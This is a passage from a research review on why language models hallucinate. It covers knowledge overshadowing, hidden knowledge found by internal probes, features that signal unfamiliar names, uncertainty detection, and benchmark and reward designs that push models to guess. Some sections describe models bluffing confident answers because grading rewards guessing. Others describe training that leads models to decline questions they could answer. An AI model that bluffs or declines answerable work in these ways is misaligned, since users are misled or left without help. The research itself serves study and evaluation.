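If a question resembles both a frequent fact and a rare one, the frequent fact may determine the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues named this "knowledge overshadowing" in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

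The follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens that the researchers treated as facts. Some of these facts shared most of their tokens but had different answers, and one answer was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The training data contained no falsehoods, but the models often gave the common answer to questions about the rare fact. Their hallucination rate, relative to how well they recalled the common fact, followed

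$$R = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $P$ is how many times as common the frequent fact is, and $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 therefore adds as much to the rate as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate rose in the same way with the length of the shared text and the size of the model. Formulas fitted to these models predicted the rates of other models, fine-tuned on artificial facts in ordinary language, with an average relative error of 8.0%.

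The effect of model size is the opposite of what the memory view suggests. Zhang and colleagues think larger models compress their data more efficiently and so merge rare facts into common patterns. But they compared models from several families, which differ in more than size. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, larger models were better at recalling people who appeared only four times. Perhaps size helps with rare facts in general but not with those that closely resemble a common one.

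Zhang and colleagues interpret overshadowing as over-generalisation. They derived an upper bound on the error for frequent facts, which falls as those facts become more common or the shared text gets longer. Hallucination about rare facts increased under the same conditions. The match is suggestive, but a better guarantee for frequent facts does not prove that a model must make more errors about rare ones.

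### Errors that association does not explain

The view might explain why a model asked for a stranger's birthday gives a date rather than a city, but not why it gives a particular date. Sun and colleagues treat such questions as a separate case in which no association is strong and the choice is close to random. For these facts, the singleton argument explains more.

Association also explains only part of the harm that Gekhman and colleagues found. Their model became less accurate even on kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could damage its answers about who founded an organisation. The fine-tuning data paired no locations with founders, so the model had no association to extend. Gekhman and colleagues think fine-tuning taught the model to give answers that weren't based on facts it had already learned.

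They tested a remedy on a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% with early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes. When they changed the answers to the unknown questions to "I don't know", the model attempted between 56% and 59% of test questions, and its accuracy on those was 61.8% both with early stopping and after 50 passes. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning teaches a model what to output when it lacks an answer.

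Some of the damage may still come from links that are too broad. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), a model trained on one text containing the word "vermilion" began to use it for the colour of human skin, polluted water and sand. The word replaced answers to which the model had previously assigned high probability. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out that most earlier studies mixed several types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which new facts cause hallucinations.

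### Whether the false inference can go without the true one

If Huang and colleagues are right, a method that stops false inferences may stop true ones too. For example, merging the two matrices prevents their small network from linking Brazil with Assembly, but also from linking Paris with French. Any change that merely weakens the preference for a small nuclear norm should have the same drawback.

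Changing the training data could be more selective. Suppose the two-by-two example concerns Brazil and Assembly, and a third person was born in Brazil but doesn't code in Assembly. This adds the row (1, 0), and the value of $x$ that minimises the nuclear norm falls from 1 to about 0.31. A few such counterexamples would weaken the false link without affecting the one between Paris and French. But developers would have to know which links are false, and a model trained on web text has far too many links for them to check.

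When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Zhang and colleagues offer a way to reduce such errors without changing the model's weights. Their method removes a word such as "African" from the prompt, compares the model's predictions with and without it, and favours answers that depend on the word. On their own test of overshadowing, this raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 20.8% to 46.8%. The method works only if the prompt contains the neglected word, so it would not help with a question about Daniel Gray's programming language that gives only his name.

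The two kinds of inference may be easier to separate than the theory suggests. Qwen inferred the true languages almost perfectly and the shuffled ones no better than chance, although its knowledge from pretraining could explain the difference. A fairer test would use true rules that pretraining did not cover and equally unfamiliar false pairings, with the same number of examples of each. Researchers could then check whether any way of training reduces the false inferences without reducing the true ones.

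## The view that models fail to use or assess what they know

A language model can give a wrong answer even though its weights contain the right one. It can also have an internal signal that it lacks the answer, yet make up an answer anyway. Some researchers think many hallucinations arise in these two ways. If they are right, many errors would remain even with more training data and more weights. Researchers should also be able to find the unused fact or signal by examining the same model in a different way.

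### Models that have the facts and choose wrongly

Hu and colleagues built a test called TrapQA to look for facts that models know but don't use. They paired scientists with similar Wikipedia profiles, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one decisive fact that ruled out one of them. Their illustrative example describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Albert Einstein and leaves Enrico Fermi. In each of the 2,925 questions, the models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Hu and colleagues also asked a separate question about the decisive fact for each scientist, to check whether the model could recall what it needed.

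| Model | Thinking | Error rate | Error rate, both facts recalled | Error rate, other questions | Share of errors with both facts recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 6.0% | 27.9% | 45.3% |
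| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34.5% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53.0% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors were on questions for which the model had recalled both facts. The models had missed both facts in at most 5.5% of their errors. Recall still mattered a great deal, since every model made fewer errors when it had both facts right. Gemini's high shares in the last column are less striking because it recalled both facts for about 97% of the questions, so most of its few errors were bound to be on those questions.

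When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight settings had no errors. The models could therefore compare profiles they were given, but they often failed to retrieve the decisive fact while making the comparison. More chain-of-thought reasoning cut the errors of Claude and DeepSeek by almost three quarters. Reasoning adds nothing to the weights, so these models already had the knowledge they needed to avoid those errors. But it helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and Gemini not at all. Gemini's lead over the other models may also be misleading, because it helped write the questions.

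### Frequent shortcuts

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a mathematical model in which a prompt contains cues that lead to different answers. Suppose someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The short distance is a cue for walking, and text that links short distances with walking is very common. The car wash is a cue for bringing the car, but text that makes this link is rarer.

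Each answer has a cue and a task that the cue brings up, such as choosing transport by distance. The theory puts a rough lower limit on how far the model favours the shortcut:

$$\frac{\text{probability of the shortcut answer}}{\text{probability of the right answer}} \gtrsim \frac{f_{\text{shortcut}}}{f_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{v_{\text{shortcut}}}{v_{\text{right}}}$$

Here $f$ is how often the pair of cue and task occurs in the pretraining data, and $v$ is how strongly the pair supports its answer. If the pairs support their answers equally strongly and the shortcut pair is nine times as common, the model gives walking a probability of about 90% or more.

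The result assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two cues. This is close to assuming what the theory is meant to explain, because a good reader would use the rest of the prompt to adjust that balance. Hu and colleagues also have a looser version, in which the prompt can shift the balance by a limited factor. If the prompt favours the right answer threefold, a shortcut that started with a ninefold advantage still has a threefold one.

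Hu and colleagues could not measure the frequencies because the models' training data are secret. They tested a simpler explanation, that models choose the more famous scientist, and measured fame by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of questions, but error rates were lower on those questions than on the rest in all eight settings. For example, GPT-5.2 with high thinking erred on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a more specific link, such as the one between a scientist and a prize. The shortcut would then be closely related to knowledge overshadowing, and researchers could test this explanation on a model with public training data.

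TrapQA also has 500 everyday questions that, like the one about the car wash, contain everything needed to answer them. One question says that the payroll office scans receipts, while the toll agency needs the original for a refund. Asked what to submit to payroll, a model chose the original. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Missing facts cannot explain these errors. But such bad advice is arguably a failure of reasoning rather than a hallucination, so the scientist questions are better evidence for this view.

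### Answers that a model can recognise but not produce

A model can fail to produce a fact even when nothing in the question points the wrong way. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Their 1,700 questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They generated 1,000 answers to each question, added the right answer if it was missing, and scored every candidate. They then defined the model's knowledge of a fact as

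$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The value of $K$ depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier the researchers trained to predict from the numbers inside the network whether an answer is correct. They made sure its training questions did not give away the test answers. If $K$ is higher with the probe than with any external score, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

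For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates included two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" 1.2% and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, so $K$ was 3/8. The probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, so $K$ was 1.

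Averaged over the three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Some of that 9% may be luck. If a model gives only four distinct wrong answers, as in the Volvo example, a random score would rank the right answer first a fifth of the time. A probe might also score a name highly because it fits the period or country, without the model having stored the fact. But luck is a poor explanation of the average gap, which was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and relation.

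Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 generated raised accuracy only modestly, from 21.2% for the models' ordinary answers to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates, which means that much of the hidden knowledge never appeared even in 1,000 attempts.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

A model that lacks a fact could still avoid hallucinating if it registered the gap and abstained. Researchers have looked for such a signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers down into more meaningful parts. At each token, the network holds a long list of numbers $x$, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder has a large dictionary of directions $d_j$ and rewrites the list as

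$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

where $b$ is a constant and nearly all the strengths $a_j$ are zero. Training penalises both a poor reconstruction and the number of directions in use. The directions that result are called features, and many of them respond to a single recognisable concept. Researchers can also test what a feature does by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to $x$ while the model is running, which is known as steering.

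Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to Gemma 2 models. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. Across all four categories, some of the same features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

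Steering showed that these features affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every time, and could even make it decline a question about a famous player. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far less often. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. But the known-name feature had little effect overall, and all the effects were weaker in larger models.

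The features also influenced how the model retrieved facts. Some parts of its attention mechanism copy details from a name to the place where the answer begins. These parts attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and steering the features could raise or lower this attention.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any chatbot training, but the features still controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Post-training had apparently connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. The connection was incomplete, because when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering the features changed this only slightly.

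### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable copy of the network out of 30 million features and followed how these features activate or suppress one another. For a question about which sport someone plays, the mechanism works roughly as follows:

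1. Features that respond to any exchange between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Declining is therefore the default.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default. The model apologises and says it has no record of him.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

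The researchers checked this by intervening in the original model. When they strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Weakening the same features in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is not. The model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, one of the study's researchers.

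This may explain why invented references are so common, even though article titles appear in many places. A model that is familiar with a name has usually stored something about it, but not necessarily any particular detail. The explanation works less well for "PGGB". An unfamiliar abbreviation should have left the default in place, yet three chatbots answered confidently. Those chatbots may work differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or something in the question may have switched the default off.

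Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from these successes. Their interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism they describe is probably real but only part of what determines whether the model answers.

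### A model that answers by default

Other models may have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B, which got 235 right and 402 wrong and declined 147. All 147 of these concerned events after the model's stated training cut-off, and its refusals nearly always began with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff". It answered every question about obscure earlier facts, although it got two thirds of them wrong.

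Kazei searched 32,768 features for differences between wrong answers and refusals. Several features were associated with refusals, including ones for hedging, apology and official language. Strengthening one of them changed the first word to a typical refusal opening in all 30 wrong answers tested. But the model went on to decline in only about a third of these cases, and forcing it to start with the same words had the same effect. The feature therefore controls how an answer begins more than whether the model goes on to make a claim.

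The wrong answers, which Kazei calls confabulations, had no such feature. The features most typical of them concerned topics, phrasing and formatting. Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default, and that its ordinary process of answering produces a confabulation when the fact is absent. If so, Qwen has no internal warning to override when it invents an answer.

This seriously challenges any general claim that models detect gaps in their knowledge, but it is not conclusive. The dictionary of features captured only about half of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and a marker could lie in the other half. Kazei also found that a Llama model with 3 billion weights declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not get right, which suggests that it declines by default, as Claude does. The difference may come from post-training. Llama's developers trained it to decline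 questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen and Gemma don't describe such a step. But the models differ in other ways too, so a fair test would apply both kinds of post-training to the same base model.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, seem to contradict Kazei, since they report that a small number of features drive hallucinations in Gemma 2 9B. They score each feature by how far it raises the wrong answer relative to the right one:

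$$C_i = a_i\, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

Here $a_i$ is the feature's strength, $d_i$ is its direction, and the two $u$'s are the output directions that favour each answer. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a feature for Sydney would score highly because it helps produce that error, but it would also be active in true statements about Sydney. A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature marks made-up answers in general, so both findings can be right.

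### Reading out uncertainty

Developers could use a warning signal even if the model itself does not act on it. One approach needs only the model's answers. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed a measure called semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means Lyon, $H$ is 0.33. If all ten differ, it is 2.3. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words.

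Semantic entropy should be high for random inventions, such as the three different birthdays that DeepSeek gave for Adam Kalai, but it will miss an error that the model repeats every time. Hu and colleagues tested several detection methods on the TrapQA answers of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Semantic entropy scored 0.528, where 0.5 is chance. The questions are unusually hard for this method because they offer only two answers, and a shortcut tends to favour the same one each time. A program that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.987, but the profiles contained the relevant facts.

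Probes can in principle detect consistent errors because they use the model's internal numbers. In the same test, three kinds of probe scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Ferrando and colleagues did somewhat better on their own questions, with an AUROC of 0.73, using a single feature that responds to text about unknown or undisclosed information. They used only the numbers present before the answer began.

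A probe can predict a model's errors accurately without detecting the model's own uncertainty. Questions about obscure people or recent years are harder, so a program given only the question could often predict an error. Kazei therefore compared each probe with several such programs. On PopQA, the set of factual questions used in the study of false inferences, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these programs, while the margin for the Llama model was 24.9 points. Size does not explain the difference, because the margin was only 5.8 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, which is more than Llama has. Llama's probe also kept about 81% of its advantage over always predicting the more common outcome when Kazei applied it to other sets of questions without retraining it.

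These results fit the earlier finding that Llama had much less hidden knowledge than Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues report that asking Llama whether an answer was true worked comparatively well, so the internal probe added less. The two studies used different versions of Llama, but both suggest that some models have a usable signal of correctness and others do not. Kazei probed each model before it had written anything, so a signal could still appear in Qwen during the answer.

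### Confidence before and after post-training

The simplest signal of uncertainty is the probability that the model gives to its own answer. This is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated. Researchers often measure calibration by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

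Here $n$ is the total number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in group $b$. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first group and 0 in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 0.1.

In OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, this error was 0.007 after pretraining and 0.074 after post-training. One possible reason for the increase is that training rewards guessing. But the comparison covers only one model, now several years old, and questions with a few fixed options, so it doesn't show how well a chatbot's free-form answers match its confidence.

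Token probabilities can be a poor guide to whether a free-form answer is correct. In Kazei's experiment with a post-trained Qwen model, the average token probability was about 0.90 in right answers and 0.86 in the rest. The five most confident made-up answers averaged about 0.95. This is partly because most tokens in an answer are ordinary words that are easy to predict from the ones before, so the average depends little on the one name or date that matters.

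Asking the model to judge an answer avoids this difficulty but is not always reliable. In the Volvo example, Gemma gave "True" a probability of 98% for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". Still, in all of Gekhman and colleagues' comparisons, this method came closer to the internal probe than any other external score did, so a model can often judge an answer better than it can produce one.

### Recovering the fact by another route

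To distinguish this view from those based on missing facts, researchers could take questions a model answered wrongly and try to get the right answers from it in other ways. They could rephrase the question, ask about the fact in isolation, let the model think for longer, or have it choose from a list. If the model then gives the right answer, it probably had the fact and failed to use it. If every method fails, the fact is probably absent from the weights, either because it wasn't in the training data or because the model failed to store it.

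*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) ran a large test of this kind, with 4 million responses from 13 models. It classified each fact by whether the model had encoded it, and then by whether the model could recall it directly, only with thinking, or not at all. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Many errors that people would have blamed on missing knowledge were failures to recall encoded facts, and thinking recovered some of those facts. Larger models had encoded more of the facts but still often failed to recall them.

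These percentages apply to the facts in that test, which its creators built with the help of web search. A test made from details that appear only once, in an obituary, would probably give a much lower figure. The share of recoverable errors in TrapQA, between 36% and 80%, also depends on how the researchers chose the questions. Estimating the share for ordinary use would require a representative sample of the questions people ask.

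They would also have to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose a share $s$ of a model's errors concern facts it has stored, and the other routes always recover those facts. If these routes also produce the right answer by luck for a share $g$ of the remaining errors, the total share recovered is

$$r = s + (1-s)\,g \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r-g}{1-g}$$

Suppose a model picks the right answer from four options for 55% of the questions it previously got wrong. If guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, only 40% of those errors concern stored facts. Researchers could estimate the guessing rate $g$ by running the same procedure on facts the model cannot have seen, such as events after its training ended. Correcting for guessing matters most when the evidence that the model knows a fact is weak, such as when it finds the answer only once in many attempts.

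A small $s$ would favour the explanations based on unseen facts and limited memory, but it would not show that models assess their knowledge well. To show that, researchers would need to check whether anything inside the model distinguishes the facts it lacks from those it has. Kazei's steering experiments give an example of absent facts. When he steered Qwen away from declining, it gave false answers to most of the questions it had declined, while nearly all its previously correct answers stayed correct, so the model had not been declining questions whose answers it knew.

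## The view that training and testing reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that much of post-training teaches models to guess when they lack an answer, because the usual scoring gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. Developers could instead use post-training to teach models to abstain. This second half of their account of hallucination is meant to explain why errors from pretraining persist. They compare models to students who bluff in written exams. People later learn the consequences of confident mistakes outside school, but developers keep evaluating models with tests scored like exams.

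### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-L$ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - L(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If the penalty $L$ is 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure of its answer would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain and take 0. If the test counts only accuracy, $L$ is 0 and the same answer earns 0.6 on average. The threshold is then zero, so even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that any right-or-wrong grading favours guessing over abstaining, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still earns more on average than abstaining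 when the search fails.

The ranking of two models can depend on the penalty. OpenAI's SimpleQA figures for o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini give the following scores per 100 questions:

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | above 0% | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 | above 50% | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | above 75% | −201 | −56 | 0 |
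| 9 | above 90% | −651 | −212 | 0 |

A penalty of only 0.05 points is enough to put the newer model ahead. The negative scores are weaker evidence of the models' judgement, because a model told about the penalty might have abstained more often.

### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine of them mark each response, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a model's software patch passes a set of tests. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept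 a bluff as correct.

Researchers have published many hallucination tests, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that another one would help much. Suppose one model always signals its uncertainty correctly, and a second is the same except that it guesses whenever the first would abstain. The second will score higher on nearly every mainstream benchmark. In OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that a good hallucination test has little effect when hundreds of other tests reward guessing. They want to change how the mainstream benchmarks are scored.

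### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose an open rubric, which means including the scoring rule in the question. For example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. Some human exams work this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in hallucination research, but most tests have left them out of the instructions. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how confident a model should be before it answers. A model that answers whenever it is more than 50% confident will do well at a penalty of 1 and badly at a penalty of 9, and a more cautious model will do the reverse. If the question states the penalty, one model can adjust how cautious it is and do best at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Graders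 can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across penalties, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

The *Nature* article reports a test of open rubrics on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the experiment used all of SimpleQA and its grading instructions. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model attempted were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9.

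This result is hard to explain if incentives are the main problem. The prompt stated the penalty, and a model that follows the rubric and accurately judges how likely its answers are to be right should not average below zero. The models may have been overconfident, in which case a better scoring rule would not be enough by itself. Or earlier training under accuracy scoring may have made guessing a habit that a sentence in the prompt couldn't undo. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

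Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard for a model to judge when it is likely to be wrong. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in that language, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate its confidence each time. They argue, though, that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. If so, overconfidence should be easier to fix than ignorance.

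### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong scoring as the benchmarks. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects abstention. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A right answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know, but every problem had an answer, so abstaining always scored 0.

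They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as word problems with missing information. All four models abstained less often after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, the three larger models abstained on 70–99% after this training, compared with 0–9% after ordinary training. The smallest model's abstention rate on the unanswerable mathematics questions hardly changed until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but the three Qwen models lost 7–10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

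The change carried over to factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had started to decline factual questions it could answer would have scored just as well. The reward still favoured guessing on problems that had an answer, since an error and an abstention both earned 0. It taught the models to spot questions with no answer, which is a different skill from noticing that they don't know a fact that does exist, such as somebody's birthday.

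### Giving abstention a score of its own

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the view directly. They trained two versions of each of two open models, with rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining. Both versions earned 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For an abstention, one version earned −1 and the other earned 0.

The training method draws a group of responses to each question and compares every reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

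$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation of } r}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group has one abstention and one wrong answer. In the first version both earn −1, so the model learns nothing from them. In the second version the abstention earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1, so their $\hat A_i$ values are +1 and −1. If the group instead has one abstention and one right answer, the abstention's $\hat A_i$ is −1. The model therefore learns to abstain mainly on questions it keeps getting wrong.

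Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four, both with and without documents to consult. The figures below are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four tests. The abstention rates are calculated from the other two rates.

| Model | Documents supplied | Abstention scored as an error: right / wrong / abstained | Abstention scored 0: right / wrong / abstained |
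| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

Changing one number in the reward cut the hallucination rate by more than half in every row. The models also tended to abstain on questions they would have got wrong. When Llama answered without documents, about 60% of its answers were right, compared with about 37% if it had declined questions at random, the same as in the first version. On questions from one test that almost no training method got right, Llama with documents abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the other 15.5%, while the version that scored abstention as an error was wrong on nearly all of them.

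The size of the reward for abstaining also affects hallucination and accuracy. With documents, Llama's hallucination rate on the test that matched its training questions was 26.9% when an abstention earned −0.5, 19.4% at 0 and 15.8% at 0.5. Its accuracy was 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5%. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 therefore lowered the hallucination rate by 7.5 percentage points and accuracy by only 1.1, while raising it again to 0.5 lowered the hallucination rate by 3.6 points and accuracy by 6.1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

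### When training teaches a model to decline everything

*KARL* (2026) reports that penalising errors with the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 can also make a model abstain far too often early in training. Many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where an abstention always scores above average. If every response in a group becomes an abstention, all the rewards are equal and the model stops learning. Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse in this way, so these rewards don't always cause it.

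Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation. They describe the choice to answer by a number $v$, which gives a probability of answering $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Developers usually add a second term to the reward that penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point $v_0$. If answering a question earns $m$ on average, the combined push on $v$ is

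$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[m - \beta(v-v_0)\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the second term. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. It weakens the push from the reward and the pull back towards the original model equally.

When the penalty for wrong answers is high, answering every question can easily lose points overall. Training then makes the model less likely to answer any question, including those it would get right, because it uses many of the same weights for all of them. Once the model has nearly stopped answering, training can do almost nothing to make it start again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. The proof covers a simplified model, not an ordinary transformer, but Che and colleagues found that within ten training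 steps, a language model with 1.5 billion weights had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

They also found that comparing responses within a group can cancel the intended penalty. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets $\hat A = -\sqrt 7$, or about −2.6, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty increases the standard deviation in the same proportion. When answers are this rare, training in effect uses a confidence threshold of 50% even if the developers wanted 90%.

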